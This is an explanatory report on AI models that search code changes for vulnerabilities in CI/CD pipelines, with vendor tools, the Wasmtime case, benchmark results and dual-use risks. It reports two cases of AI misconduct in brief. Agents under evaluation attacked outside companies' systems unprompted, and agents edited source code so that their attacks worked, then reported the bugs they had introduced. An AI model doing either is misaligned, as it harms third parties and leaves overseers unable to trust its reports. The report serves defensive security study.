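# AI vulnerability discovery in CI/CD pipelines and its dual-use risks

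## What is a CI/CD pipeline, and why put an AI model in it?

A CI/CD pipeline is the chain of automated steps that builds, tests and releases software each time someone changes its code. CI stands for continuous integration (merging each programmer's changes into the shared code often, and testing them as they arrive), and CD stands for continuous delivery (keeping the shared code ready to release at any time). Pipelines have long included some automatic search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break a security rule the software should enforce. In 2026 GitHub, Anthropic and Amazon each released tools that use a large language model for part of this search. An attacker can use a similar model to search the same code.

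### One change, from pull request to release

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants to let customers download their old invoices. The shop keeps its code on a site such as GitHub, in a repository that stores all the files and their full history. The programmer makes a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and writes the feature there, saving the work in steps called commits. When the feature seems ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code. Colleagues can then look at the diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes, and comment on any of them.

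Opening the pull request also starts the pipeline. A server fetches the changed code and builds it, turning the source files into a runnable program and pulling in any outside libraries it needs. The server then runs tests, which are small programs that check, for instance, that an invoice for two items lists two items. Security scanners usually run around this point too. If everything passes and a colleague approves, someone merges the pull request, which adds the change to the main code. The pipeline builds the software again, may run some slower tests, and releases the new version by putting it on the shop's servers. Teams may release minutes after a merge or save up weeks of changes first.

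Now suppose the invoice page has a flaw. It takes an invoice number from the customer's browser and returns that invoice without checking whether it belongs to that customer. Any customer can read another customer's bill by requesting its number. The tests all pass because the programmer only tried invoices that the test customer owned.

### What static analysis and fuzzing miss

Static analysis tools, such as GitHub's CodeQL, check code by fixed rules without running it. A typical rule traces user input through the program and raises an alert if the input reaches a database command without being cleaned first. These tools are quick and can inspect code that no test ever runs, but they find only flaws that someone has written a rule for, in languages they can parse. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that no algorithm can decide for every possible program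 whether some path through it leads to an unsafe state. Practical analyzers therefore approximate, which causes false alarms, missed flaws or both.

Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. It is good at finding memory errors in languages like C, and each crash comes with the input that caused it, which leaves little doubt that the bug is real. It needs a program that runs, a small driver to feed in the inputs, and time, which is limited when a programmer is waiting for the pipeline to finish. Fuzzers tend to miss flaws that cause no visible failure, and flaws in code that only an unlikely sequence of inputs can reach.

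The invoice flaw would probably get past both, because the program never crashes and no dangerous text goes anywhere it shouldn't. The flaw is a missing line of code, and the rule that line would enforce exists only in the shop's idea of who may read what. The team could write a custom rule for invoices, but only if it had thought of the problem. CSET lists complex business logic among the things automated techniques find hard, along with flaws that depend on many changes of state between components. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives the example of an administrators' page that returns a database password in plain text. Static analysis raises no alert because the page does what its author intended, and a scanner that signs in as an ordinary user never reaches the page. AWS was selling a product when it chose that example, but the reasoning seems right for any checker that has no information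 about what the program is for.

A language model can often infer that notion from function names, comments and neighboring code, and so may detect that every other page in the shop checks ownership and this one doesn't. According to CSET, most vulnerabilities that people discover each year are variants of known patterns, which suits a system trained on enormous amounts of existing code. A model can also work with the older tools. An agent, which is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as file search and code execution, can write the driver for a fuzzer, run it, read the crash and try again. Using a model this way doesn't change the kinds of flaws the fuzzer finds.

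### Where the model goes

The pull request is the obvious place for an AI scan because, as GitHub argues, developers already review and approve changes there. GitHub announced a public preview in July 2026 (*Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests*) and released the feature generally on October 15 under a new name, AI Scan for pull requests (*AI Scan for pull requests generally available*, 2026). The scan runs when someone opens a pull request and again after each new commit. According to GitHub's manual for the feature, *AI Scan for pull requests*, it needs no build and may search the rest of the repository for context before it flags anything. Findings appear beside CodeQL's with an "AI" label, usually with a suggested fix. They are advisory and cannot block a merge, so the shop's programmer could read a warning and merge the change anyway.

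The scan has gaps. It covers languages and frameworks that CodeQL does not, such as PHP, shell scripts and Terraform configuration. AI Scan would therefore examine the invoice change if the shop writes PHP, but only CodeQL would if the shop writes Python. GitHub sorts findings into nine categories, and none is specifically for missing ownership checks, although "broken access control" comes close. The scan also skips pull requests from forks, which are copies of a repository under another account. Strangers usually send changes to open-source projects from forks, so AI Scan leaves out much of the code that a maintainer has most reason to distrust.

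Any check that starts from a diff also has a deeper difficulty. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, describe a real pull request that accepted an identifier from the user, much like the invoice number. The code that looked up the identifier failed to confine the search to the user's own project, but that code was old and did not appear in the diff. Someone who read only the changed lines could not have established the flaw.

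This is one reason to scan the whole repository from time to time. Another is that code nobody changes never appears in a pull request. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) introduced a product of this kind for business customers on April 30. A team picks a repository, or one directory within it, and can set scans to recur. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes scans as running when the team chooses, independent of any release. The model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.7, traces how data moves between files. A separate validation stage examines each finding before an analyst sees it, and the report gives the model's confidence, the flaw's apparent severity and steps to reproduce it. The model also proposes a patch, which a person has to approve.

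GitHub also offers whole-repository scans. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026), dated October 28, announces that AI Scan now extends to languages CodeQL already covers, because rules can miss things there too. This fills part of the gap for a team that writes Python, but the scan may only catch a flaw after the change has gone live. *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) says both kinds of scan work alongside code reviews by Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant.

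The last place to use a model in the pipeline is just before release, when there is a running program to attack. A penetration test is an authorized attack on one's own system, and companies have traditionally hired people to do it. AWS says cost limits most customers to testing their most critical applications once a year or once a quarter. Its automated version became generally available in March 2026 as part of AWS Security Agent, and in June AWS (2026) renamed it Continuum penetration testing. The customer supplies an address, accounts with different levels of privilege and, ideally, the source code and design documents. Agents look for weaknesses and then try to exploit each one to confirm it. In AWS's example, a team starts a test when a new payment feature is ready and gets confirmed findings within hours, when it might otherwise wait weeks for the next scheduled test. AWS charges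 $50 for each hour of the agents' work, and an average application takes about 24 such hours, so a test costs around $1,200, which is cheap for a penetration test but far too expensive to repeat on every commit.

### More code than people can read

The most pressing reason to automate review is volume. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, a post by the company's chief technology officer about a failure that lasted nearly eight hours, disclosed that monthly commits on the site had grown from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. Merged pull requests had reached about 130 million a month. Completed runs of GitHub Actions, the company's own CI/CD service, went from somewhere between 15 and 30 million early in the year to about 115 million. (The chart dips every week, so these are presumably daily counts.)

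The rise looks even steeper when compared with 2025, though that comparison may be misleading. GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse*, reported nearly 1 billion commits for all of 2025 and an average of 43.2 million merged pull requests a month. Merged pull requests have roughly tripled since then, while commits seem to have grown about thirtyfold. Either GitHub counts commits differently in the two posts, or people and agents now commit in much smaller steps and throw away more of what they write. The pull-request figure is the better guide to reviewers' workload, and most teams couldn't hire enough reviewers to keep up with a threefold rise in about a year.

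GitHub published these numbers in a post explaining an outage and did not say who or what wrote the extra code. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* connected the growth to AI coding tools, which is plausible but an inference. Chen and colleagues argue that coding agents turn generated code straight into pull requests, which increases both the number of possibly unsafe changes and the work of assessing them. This explains why people want an automatic reviewer, but it doesn't show that a model is a good one. A reviewer that raises many false alarms would add to the work of assessing changes.

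### How the capability arrived

Until recently, AI models were not capable enough for this work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November survey led by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces how that changed. It adapts the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, which sets each level by how much of the work a human still has to do.

| Level | What the system can do | When systems first found real flaws this way |
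|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action | |
| A2 | Carry out the specific steps that a person prescribes | Early 2024 |
| A3 | Plan and run the task, while a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck | Later in 2024 |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without human help | Around June 2025 |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work across many of them for long periods | July 2026 |

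A system reaches a level only if most of its results are correct. This standard measures precision, the share of the system's reports that are correct, and leaves out missed flaws because nobody knows how many there are in real software. That omission is serious for a pipeline, because the flaws a system misses are released with the software.

In early 2024, models did small jobs inside processes that people had designed, such as drafting a fix for a scanner's alert. Later that year, Google's agent Big Sleep found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's maintainers. The commercial agent XBOW took discovery to A4 around June 2025, when companies that pay for bug reports through HackerOne judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, produced systems that found and patched flaws in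 open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues treat the flaws that the organizers planted there as benchmark evidence, which is weaker than discoveries in the wild. By October 2025, agents could also write and check fixes unaided, and Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects.

The next system was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026. By May it had found flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years, and independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached A4 for discovery within about ten months of the first system. In the A5 entry, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked outside companies' systems without anyone directing them to, and found and exploited unknown flaws.

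Lbath and colleagues used language-model agents for most of the reading and scoring behind these dates, which drew on about 53,000 sources. Two of the researchers then reviewed every step and agreed with the agents' autonomy level on 90% of the steps they kept. A bigger concern is that much of the evidence comes from developers reporting on their own systems. When the team discarded results with no checkable details or outside confirmation, the A4 date for discovery moved only from June to August 2025, but the A4 date for checking a patch moved almost a year, to September 2026. So the 2025 date looks reliable for finding and proving flaws but much less certain for judging whether a fix is right. The scale also records the best that any system has shown, and a routine pull-request scan may fall well short of that.

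### Dual use

All of this is dual use, meaning that it serves both defenders and attackers. Lbath and colleagues divide the work into finding a flaw, proving it, patching it and checking the patch, and they class only patching as mainly defensive. The overlap is clearest in the proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows a flaw is real. Maintainers use it to settle whether a report deserves attention. As CSET notes, trying the attack again after a patch also helps to test the fix, though a failed attack doesn't prove the code safe. The same proof is useful to attackers because it may already be most of a working attack. AWS makes customers prove that they control a domain before its agents will test it. The service has to provide this safeguard because the technique works just as well on somebody else's system. A patch, by contrast, protects people only once someone with the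 right to change the software installs it.

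## How does a model check a code change for vulnerabilities?

A model that checks a pull request starts from the diff and must decide whether somebody could misuse the changed code. Vendors use different numbers of steps to do this and don't document all of them, but the published designs overlap a lot, and one real flaw is enough to illustrate a whole run.

### A flaw outside the diff

Wasmtime is an open-source program that runs other programs, called guests, in a sandbox that should prevent even a malicious guest from harming the host machine. Guests are in a format called WebAssembly. They can keep lists called tables, and the instruction table.fill writes one value into consecutive entries in a table. A guest can define its own tables and import others, so Wasmtime numbers tables in two ways. A module-level index counts all the tables, starting with the imported ones. A defined-table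 index counts only the tables that the guest defines. Both indexes start at zero, so if a guest imports two tables and defines one, the table it defines has module-level index 2 and defined-table index 0.

NVD's *CVE-2026-34946 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, traces the flaw to a refactoring, a reorganization of code meant to preserve its behavior. The refactoring changed how compiled code refers to tables, but the code for Winch, one of Wasmtime's two main compilers, was not updated. The runtime (the part of Wasmtime that carries out the instruction) then expected a defined-table index, while Winch still passed a module-level index. As a result, a guest program could make Wasmtime change the wrong table, or look for a table that didn't exist and crash the host.

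A reviewer with only the diff of that refactoring sees a function that takes a defined-table index and correctly uses it as one. The refactoring made Winch's call to the function wrong without changing that line. Each piece of code makes sense by itself, and both kinds of index are presumably plain numbers at that point, so the build succeeds.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case in a benchmark of real changes that introduced vulnerabilities. A review gets credit only if it connects the mismatched indexes to an access on the wrong table. A general warning that the call might go out of bounds gets no credit, which seems fair because a programmer who acted on it would probably add a bounds check and leave the two numbering schemes in conflict.

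### One run, step by step

Opening or updating a pull request usually starts a run, as with GitHub's AI Scan. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that reviews pull requests with several agents, which teams can also set to wait until someone requests a review in a comment. This saves money on busy repositories. The harness, the program that supplies the model's tools and runs its loop, then provides the diff, the commit message and a copy of the repository. OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* recommends giving the agent read-only access and specifying the exact starting and ending revisions, so that the model examines the intended change.

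The commit message helps because it states what the author was trying to do. *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes VIC-RAgent, a system in which a dedicated agent sorts the change into a type, such as bug fix or refactoring, and looks for gaps between the stated goal and the code. A refactoring should change nothing that a user can observe, so the natural check for Wasmtime's refactoring is whether every caller moved to the new scheme. But the commit's author may be mistaken or dishonest. Yang and colleagues instruct their agents not to infer safety from stated intent.

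The model next searches for unchanged code that the change affects. Yang and colleagues instruct the agent to start with the changed functions and follow their callers, the functions they call and the data they share. The agent checks whether the change breaks an assumption about types, bounds, ownership or error handling. For Wasmtime, a search for all uses of the table.fill function should find Winch's call. Some tools limit how far this search goes. OpenAI's *Scan code changes for security* describes a scan that uses the repository for context but covers only the diff and the code that directly supports it. Winch's call is one step away and should be covered, but a flaw several steps away might not be.

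Once it has the relevant code, the model writes a hypothesis. A useful hypothesis specifies what the attacker controls, which operation goes wrong, which security condition fails and what harm follows. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's own scanner, which requires an agent to name the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses before it can file a report. This rule filters out reports of actions the person already has permission to take, such as writing to a database. In the Wasmtime case, the attacker is whoever wrote the guest program, the boundary is the sandbox, and the security condition is that Winch and the runtime must number tables the same way.

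To support the hypothesis, the model traces untrusted data from the point where an attacker supplies it to the operation it corrupts. On the online shop's invoice page, the model would follow the invoice number from the customer's request to the database lookup, watching for an ownership check. In Wasmtime, the guest program picks a table, Winch turns that choice into an index inside the compiled code, and the runtime uses the index to look up a table under the other scheme. If the attacker can't influence every step, the flaw may be an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability.

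The next step is to try to refute the hypothesis, because a model that has just argued for a flaw is a poor judge of it. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) describes a stage in which Claude rechecks each result and tries to prove or disprove it. Cloudflare's process is stricter, with ordinary code first confirming that the files a finding cites exist. An isolated agent then tries only to disprove the finding and can't file any of its own. In the Wasmtime case, a skeptic would ask whether anything converts the index before it reaches the runtime, and what happens when the table doesn't exist. The second answer affects how serious the flaw is. According to NVD, Winch supports too few features for the mix-up to do more than crash the host or alter the wrong table, and the flaw's severity score is a moderate 5.9 out of 10.

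Refutation can also throw out real flaws. When Chen, Sun and colleagues removed VIC-RAgent's strict final check in a test on 241 commits, the system caught nine more of the harmful commits but raised eight more false alarms. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, which is now an old model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer ones.

Running the code can settle many of these arguments. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security, the code-scanning product tries to reproduce a suspected flaw in an isolated container that it deletes afterward, and keeps the output as evidence. Cloudflare requires proof of a vulnerability through a test that runs against the unmodified code, because agents would sometimes edit the source to make their attack work and then report the bug they had created. Agents also often lack the right environment for a test. Cloudflare gave them a wishlist for missing tools,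 and they wrote to it 25,472 times across 128 repositories.

Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof as fake. This is understandable with 13,841 findings in its queue, but the rule will discard some real flaws. Yang and colleagues describe a Firefox change that let one part of the browser write to data while another part was reading it. The memory checker reported nothing when a test ran the relevant code, but comparing the source with the later fix showed that the change lacked the necessary synchronization. Unlike Cloudflare, OpenAI keeps findings it fails to reproduce and marks them unvalidated. Many pull-request checks never run the code, partly for speed and partly because running a stranger's code inside a pipeline is itself risky.

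Finally, the model reports the remaining findings, usually with a location, an explanation, a severity and a suggested fix. Anthropic's service tags each finding as important, minor or pre-existing, meaning that the pull request didn't introduce the bug. The Wasmtime bug would be a good test of the pre-existing tag, because the bug is new even though the faulty line is old. The obvious fix is to make Winch pass a defined-table index.

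### How PRGuard separates naming from proving

PRGuard, which Chen and colleagues built for the pull-request study *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, separates naming a vulnerability from proving it more sharply than most systems do. If a model goes straight from the diff to a verdict, its first guess may determine which code it fetches and how it interprets that code.

A conventional program first collects callers, definitions, other places that handle the same value, and other routes to the same sensitive operation. A model then describes what the change does, writing "unknown" for anything the code doesn't establish. It isn't allowed to suggest a vulnerability yet. Next, the system fetches more code, guided partly by a small library of mechanisms behind past flaws. It also lists places to check based on the change alone, so that a bad match in the library can't displace them.

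A model names candidate vulnerabilities only at this stage. For each one, it records what the attacker can do, how the attack would reach the flaw, what harm would follow and which evidence is still missing. It may keep an incomplete but plausible candidate at low confidence, but must drop any that the code contradicts.

A separate call to the model, the validator, tests these candidates against the repository and can't introduce new ones. For Wasmtime, the candidate would be that table.fill can act on the wrong table under Winch. To prove this, the validator would have to point to places in the code showing that the guest program can choose the table, that Winch passes a module-level index, that the runtime reads it as a defined-table index, and that nothing converts it in between. If a function's definition is missing, the validator can request it by name, up to a limit, and try again.

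PRGuard marks each candidate vulnerability as validated, downgraded (a link is missing, or the problem isn't really about security) or rejected. A fixed policy then determines the verdict. PRGuard blocks the merge if any candidate is validated, comments if any is downgraded but none is validated, and otherwise approves the change. A final call to the model writes the review but cannot change the verdict. Throughout, PRGuard treats the pull request's description, comments and tests as claims to check, because an attacker could have written them.

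The design seems to help the model prove flaws. Given only the diffs of 19 vulnerable pull requests, GPT-5.5 identified the right flaw in 13 cases and proved it in 6. With the full system, it identified 14 and proved 12. The full system also gives the model much more code, so separating the two jobs may explain only part of the improvement.

Access to more code isn't enough by itself, though. Chen and colleagues let a general coding agent search whole repositories without PRGuard's restrictions. Three of the pull requests needed evidence from code that played a similar role elsewhere but had no direct link to the change. The agent reviewed each of these twice and blocked the merge in four of the six runs, but it never identified the real flaw. This result only hints that a reviewer needs help choosing where to look, because there were only three cases and they were chosen for being hard.

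### Fast checks and deep scans

How many of these steps a system can run depends on how long the user will wait. A programmer with an open pull request wants an answer in minutes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models in general-purpose coding harnesses averaged between 1.4 and 20.8 minutes per change. Scans of a whole codebase take far longer.

| System | What it examines | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
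| PRGuard | One pull request and related code | Median of 79 to 167 seconds |
| Code Review from Anthropic | One pull request, in the context of the full codebase | 20 minutes on average |
| First Codex Security scan from OpenAI | A whole repository and its history of commits | Several hours for some repositories, multiple days for larger ones |
| Harness from Cloudflare | A whole repository, plus others that depend on it | Hours for a complex repository, and just over 14 in the worst case |

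A deep scan begins by mapping the software because it has no diff to start from. Codex Security writes a threat model that lists where outside data enters, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and the riskiest components. The team can correct this threat model. In Cloudflare's harness, three agents map the code, then others look for particular classes of attack by compiling pieces of the code and trying to crash them. Further agents look for neglected areas and follow dependencies into other repositories. The work is split into hundreds of separate investigations because a single agent fills its working memory after covering a small part of a large codebase and begins to lose what it found.

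Some of the time also goes to repeated runs. A single run of Cloudflare's first, simpler version found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, mostly the less subtle ones. Cloudflare runs its big scans periodically and recommends smaller harnesses for pull requests. OpenAI's later scans are usually quicker than the first because they concentrate on new commits.

A deep search found the Wasmtime flaw after release. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), from the Bytecode Alliance, the organization behind the project, describes a three-week effort with a harness that analyzed the code and tried to reproduce each suspected bug. The effort found 11 vulnerabilities, including this one, in a project that already used continuous fuzzing. It found fewer after the first week and nothing new in the third. A fast check during the refactoring might have caught the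 mismatch with much less effort. Instead, the team had to ship fixes for three release lines and ask users to upgrade.

The maintainers now plan to explore continuous scanning and to require a model-based search before any future feature receives the project's highest level of support. That seems a sensible compromise because, unlike most pull requests, a new feature can wait a few hours for a scan.

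### Should a finding block the merge?

Sites such as GitHub let a repository's administrators require certain checks to pass before anyone can merge a change. A checker can therefore block a merge, or it can leave comments and let people decide. GitHub's AI Scan only comments. Anthropic's Code Review always reports a neutral result, which never blocks a merge, but it also publishes a count of findings by severity that a team can use to set up its own blocking check. The result is neutral even when the review crashes or runs out of time, so a team that sees no findings should check that the review finished.

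Some scanners can block a code change. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Security CLI* (2026) describes a command-line version of OpenAI's scanner that can fail a build when a finding reaches a chosen severity. Qodex, a small vendor, says in its manual *PR review check run* that its tool blocks changes only if a team turns that option on. Even then, only verified findings count, and by default only critical ones. OpenAI suggests starting with comments and studying the results before making the check mandatory.

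A gate is useful because people ignore comments, especially when an automatic reviewer leaves a lot of them. But a false alarm can hold up an urgent repair, and a team that has to override the gate every week will soon do so without reading the findings. Whether the benefit outweighs these problems depends mostly on the checker's precision, but models can also give different answers about the same code, which good average precision doesn't fix.

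Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on 44 vulnerable pull requests. Its decision on whether to block changed between runs for up to 25% of them. The policy that converts findings into verdicts is fixed, so the decisions changed because the findings did. Whether the review named the right flaw changed in only about 7% of cases, but this figure may understate the inconsistency because many of the flaws were easy to name from a diff that visibly removed a protection. Still, the results suggest that variation in the model's findings affects review comments less than blocking decisions.

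Suppose a checker blocks a certain vulnerable change with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The change will pass at least once in *k* runs with probability 1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If *p* is 80%, three runs are enough about half the time. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because each new commit may start another run. Repeated runs also make it more likely that a harmless change will be blocked. If the checker has a 5% chance of a false block on each run, it has about a 40% chance of blocking a harmless pull request at least once over ten commits. Real runs aren't independent, and results probably vary much less for clear cases than for borderline ones, which are the cases people argue about. The programmer also can't tell whether a block disappeared because the last edit fixed the problem or because the model's output happened to change.

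### Turning a finding into a fixed check

A way around this is to use the model to find flaws and predictable tests to decide which changes pass. Once a person has confirmed a finding, the team can write a regression test that fails while the flaw is present and passes once it's gone. The pipeline then runs the test on every later change, at almost no cost and normally with the same result each time.

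In Cloudflare's harness, every confirmed finding comes with a test and a proposed patch. A fixing agent adapts both to the repository's style and runs the test, which must fail before the patch and pass after it. Patches that fail the test or break something else go to a person. Successful patches do too, because the agent can't merge code. For Wasmtime, a suitable test would check that table.fill changes the right table under each compiler.

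A static analysis rule can catch a whole family of bugs, such as any call that passes a module-level index where the runtime needs a defined-table index, while a regression test only protects against the return of one bug. Language models may be able to write such rules too. Yang and colleagues cite KNighter, a 2025 system that uses language models to create static analysis checkers. The rule should run as its own step in the pipeline, since agents may not use it otherwise. Cloudflare connected its hunting agents to the static analysis tool Semgrep, but they didn't use it once in a month.

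Fixed checks also go out of date. One of the other flaws in Wasmtime's April release was a critical bug in the rules that Cranelift, the project's older compiler, uses to generate machine code. Researchers had formally verified those rules by proving them correct against a mathematical model, but nobody had updated that model for the changes in version 32, which introduced the bug. When the team updated it, the verification flagged the same bug that the language models had found. The Bytecode Alliance now wants the pipeline to run that verification on every change to the rules.

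## How many vulnerabilities do models catch before code is merged?

In the most careful test so far, the strongest models found about three in four of the vulnerabilities that real code changes had introduced, a share called recall. But the test included only changes later found to be vulnerable, and most pull requests are harmless. A team using an AI reviewer also needs to know how often it raises false alarms, and published evidence on that is limited.

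### Replaying changes that went wrong

SecPRBench, the benchmark that includes the Wasmtime case, tests this on 265 code changes. Yang and colleagues released it in October 2026, drawing the changes from nine open-source projects in C, C++ and Rust: Firefox, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, OpenSSL, curl, FFmpeg, FreeType, Redis, SQLite and Wasmtime. In all but seven cases, a programmer accidentally introduced a vulnerability, the project merged it, and somebody fixed it between January 2025 and June 2026. The other seven are failed repairs of an older flaw. Whatever review these projects had at the time missed all of these flaws, so a model that finds one improves on that review. The benchmark can't show how many flaws human reviewers catch that a model would miss.

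Many earlier benchmarks start from a fix and undo it, which produces a diff centered on the lines relevant to the flaw. Finding the commit that introduced the flaw is harder because security advisories usually name only the fix. *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading algorithms for this task, and the algorithms scored only 33% to 40% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

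Yang and colleagues had an agent trace each flaw to the change that introduced it, then checked its answer. In the standard check, they built the software before the change, after the change, and after the change with the later repair added. They ran the same proof of vulnerability on all three versions, and the failure had to appear only in the second version. Mechanical checks of this kind settled 217 cases, and people judged the other 48.

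The agent gets the usual inputs but no Git history or web search. As in the Wasmtime case, it earns credit only if it explains the root cause, which means identifying what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition breaks. Claude Opus 5.5 grades the agent's answer. Before checking for a match, it writes three to six criteria that distinguish the flaw from similar bugs nearby.

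Opus 5.5 is both the judge and one of the models under test, so it could favor its own reports. Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and the two agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. The choice of judge changed the verdict on only seven of Opus 5.5's own reports, four in its favor and three against.

### Results for eight models

Each model reviewed every change once in a general-purpose coding harness. OpenAI's models ran in the Codex CLI and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code. The costs are estimates.

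| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Recall | Cost per scan | Minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
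| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The differences in recall among the top four models are small enough to be chance, but the differences in cost are large. For a team that merges 1,000 changes a month, Opus 5.5 would cost about $440 and GLM 5.3 about $5,000 for nearly the same recall. GPT-6 luna would cost about $20 and still find more than half of the flaws, so even a small project could probably afford some AI review.

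The top four models outperformed the rest on flaws that were hard to find. Every model except MiniMax M3 caught at least 90% of the flaws that six or more of the other seven models found. Of the flaws that only one to three other models found, the top four caught about half, while Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna caught between 10% and 19%. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws.

Models are improving quickly. With the same harness and reasoning effort, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, so the 20-point gain took about three months at most. Yang and colleagues found no clear difference in recall between flaws fixed before and after the models' training cutoffs, so there is no clear sign that memorization of public vulnerabilities inflated the results.

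### Right file, wrong flaw

In 68% of the cases where the agent missed a vulnerability, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. In about 22% of misses, it opened the right file and reported nothing, and in about 9% it reported problems only in other files. The agent almost never failed to open the right file, but this shows little skill because the diff nearly always includes that file.

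Models can flag the right file but misdiagnose the flaw, as happened with a nine-line change to curl. The change left a request's path pointing into memory that curl frees when it closes the connection, so curl could later read memory it no longer owned. All eight models reported on that file. Four described a leak, the opposite problem, in which a program never frees memory it has finished with. OpenAI's three models called the line a logic bug. GLM 5.3 noted that the path pointed into memory belonging to the connection, but concluded that the code had a leak and only a latent hazard. A programmer who believed the leak diagnosis might add code to free the memory sooner, which could make the real flaw worse.

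About half of these rejected reports named a function that held the flaw, and a good engineer might have found the real problem from there. The scoring may therefore be too harsh if a review is meant to direct a person to the right code, though nobody tested this with engineers. But the models' choice of location carries little information. When Yang and colleagues gave the models the repaired versions of the changes, more than nine in ten of the reports with any findings still pointed to a file that had held the flaw. Scoring by file alone would count 75% of the reviews of repaired code as detections, compared with an average recall of 63% on the vulnerable code. A reviewer could do well on such a test by commenting on the most security-sensitive file in every diff, without understanding the code.

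### Which flaws are hardest?

Recall also depends on the kind of flaw. The averages here cover all eight models.

| Type of flaw | Cases | Average recall | Best model's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety (using memory that the program shouldn't touch) | 125 | 73% | 86% |
| Integer overflow (a number too big for its storage) | 44 | 63% | 84% |
| Logic error | 86 | 51% | 70% |
| Concurrency (two parts of a program interfering with each other) | 10 | 44% | 60% |

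Models do best on memory errors, which fuzzers are also good at finding. They do worse on logic errors, the closest category here to the online shop's missing ownership check. The strongest argument for adding a model to the pipeline was that it could catch errors like that one. Part of the gap may come from the choice of projects, because about a third of the logic errors are in V8, where the models did worst overall. But every model also did worse on logic errors outside V8, by 4 to 22 points. There are too few concurrency errors to conclude much about them.

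Flaws that spread across files are also harder to find. The models found about 70% of flaws that a single file was enough to explain, but under 40% of those that needed five or more. The difficulty of reading large changes doesn't fully explain this gap, because even among diffs that touched two to five files, recall fell from 77% for flaws confined to one file to 55% for flaws that involved two or more. How long a flaw had survived before somebody fixed it had no clear relation to whether models could find it.

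### Do security harnesses help?

The direct reviews used general coding tools with a security prompt. Yang and colleagues also tested two harnesses designed for security work, OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Defending Code reference harness, and compared each with a direct review by the same model.

| Setup | Recall | Findings per scan | Cost per scan | Minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
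| GPT-5.6 sol, direct | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 sol in Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 | 7.3 |
| Opus 5.5, direct | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 | 1.1 |
| Opus 5.5 in Defending Code | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 | 7.6 |

(Costs and times are means for GPT-5.6 sol and medians for Opus 5.5. The Opus rows cover the 260 changes that the Anthropic harness finished.)

Codex Security cost five times as much as direct review and lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it often reported nothing. Direct review alone found 31 of the flaws, and Codex Security reported nothing at all on 21 of those. Every change in the benchmark is vulnerable, so reporting nothing is always a miss, but it may be a good policy on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues also turned off some of the features customers pay for. They ran a static scan of the diff, without teams of agents and without long builds or tests,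 so the product had little chance to reproduce suspected flaws.

The Defending Code harness raised recall by 7.7 points over direct review, at about ten times the cost. It found all ten concurrency flaws, while no direct review found more than six. It also found six flaws that every direct review had missed, but the six reports that contained them listed between 14 and 32 findings each. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that a programmer who read only the first finding in each report would do better with the harness than with a direct review. The harness finds more flaws mainly because it reports more findings, all of which somebody has to read.

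### The same test inside one company

Open-source systems code differs a lot from the code that most companies write, so a test on Airbnb's code is useful. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) uses 40 of the company's own pull requests that had introduced a vulnerability. Outside researchers, paid penetration testers and Airbnb's engineers had reported the flaws. Models reviewed each pull request with the prompt Airbnb uses in its pipeline.

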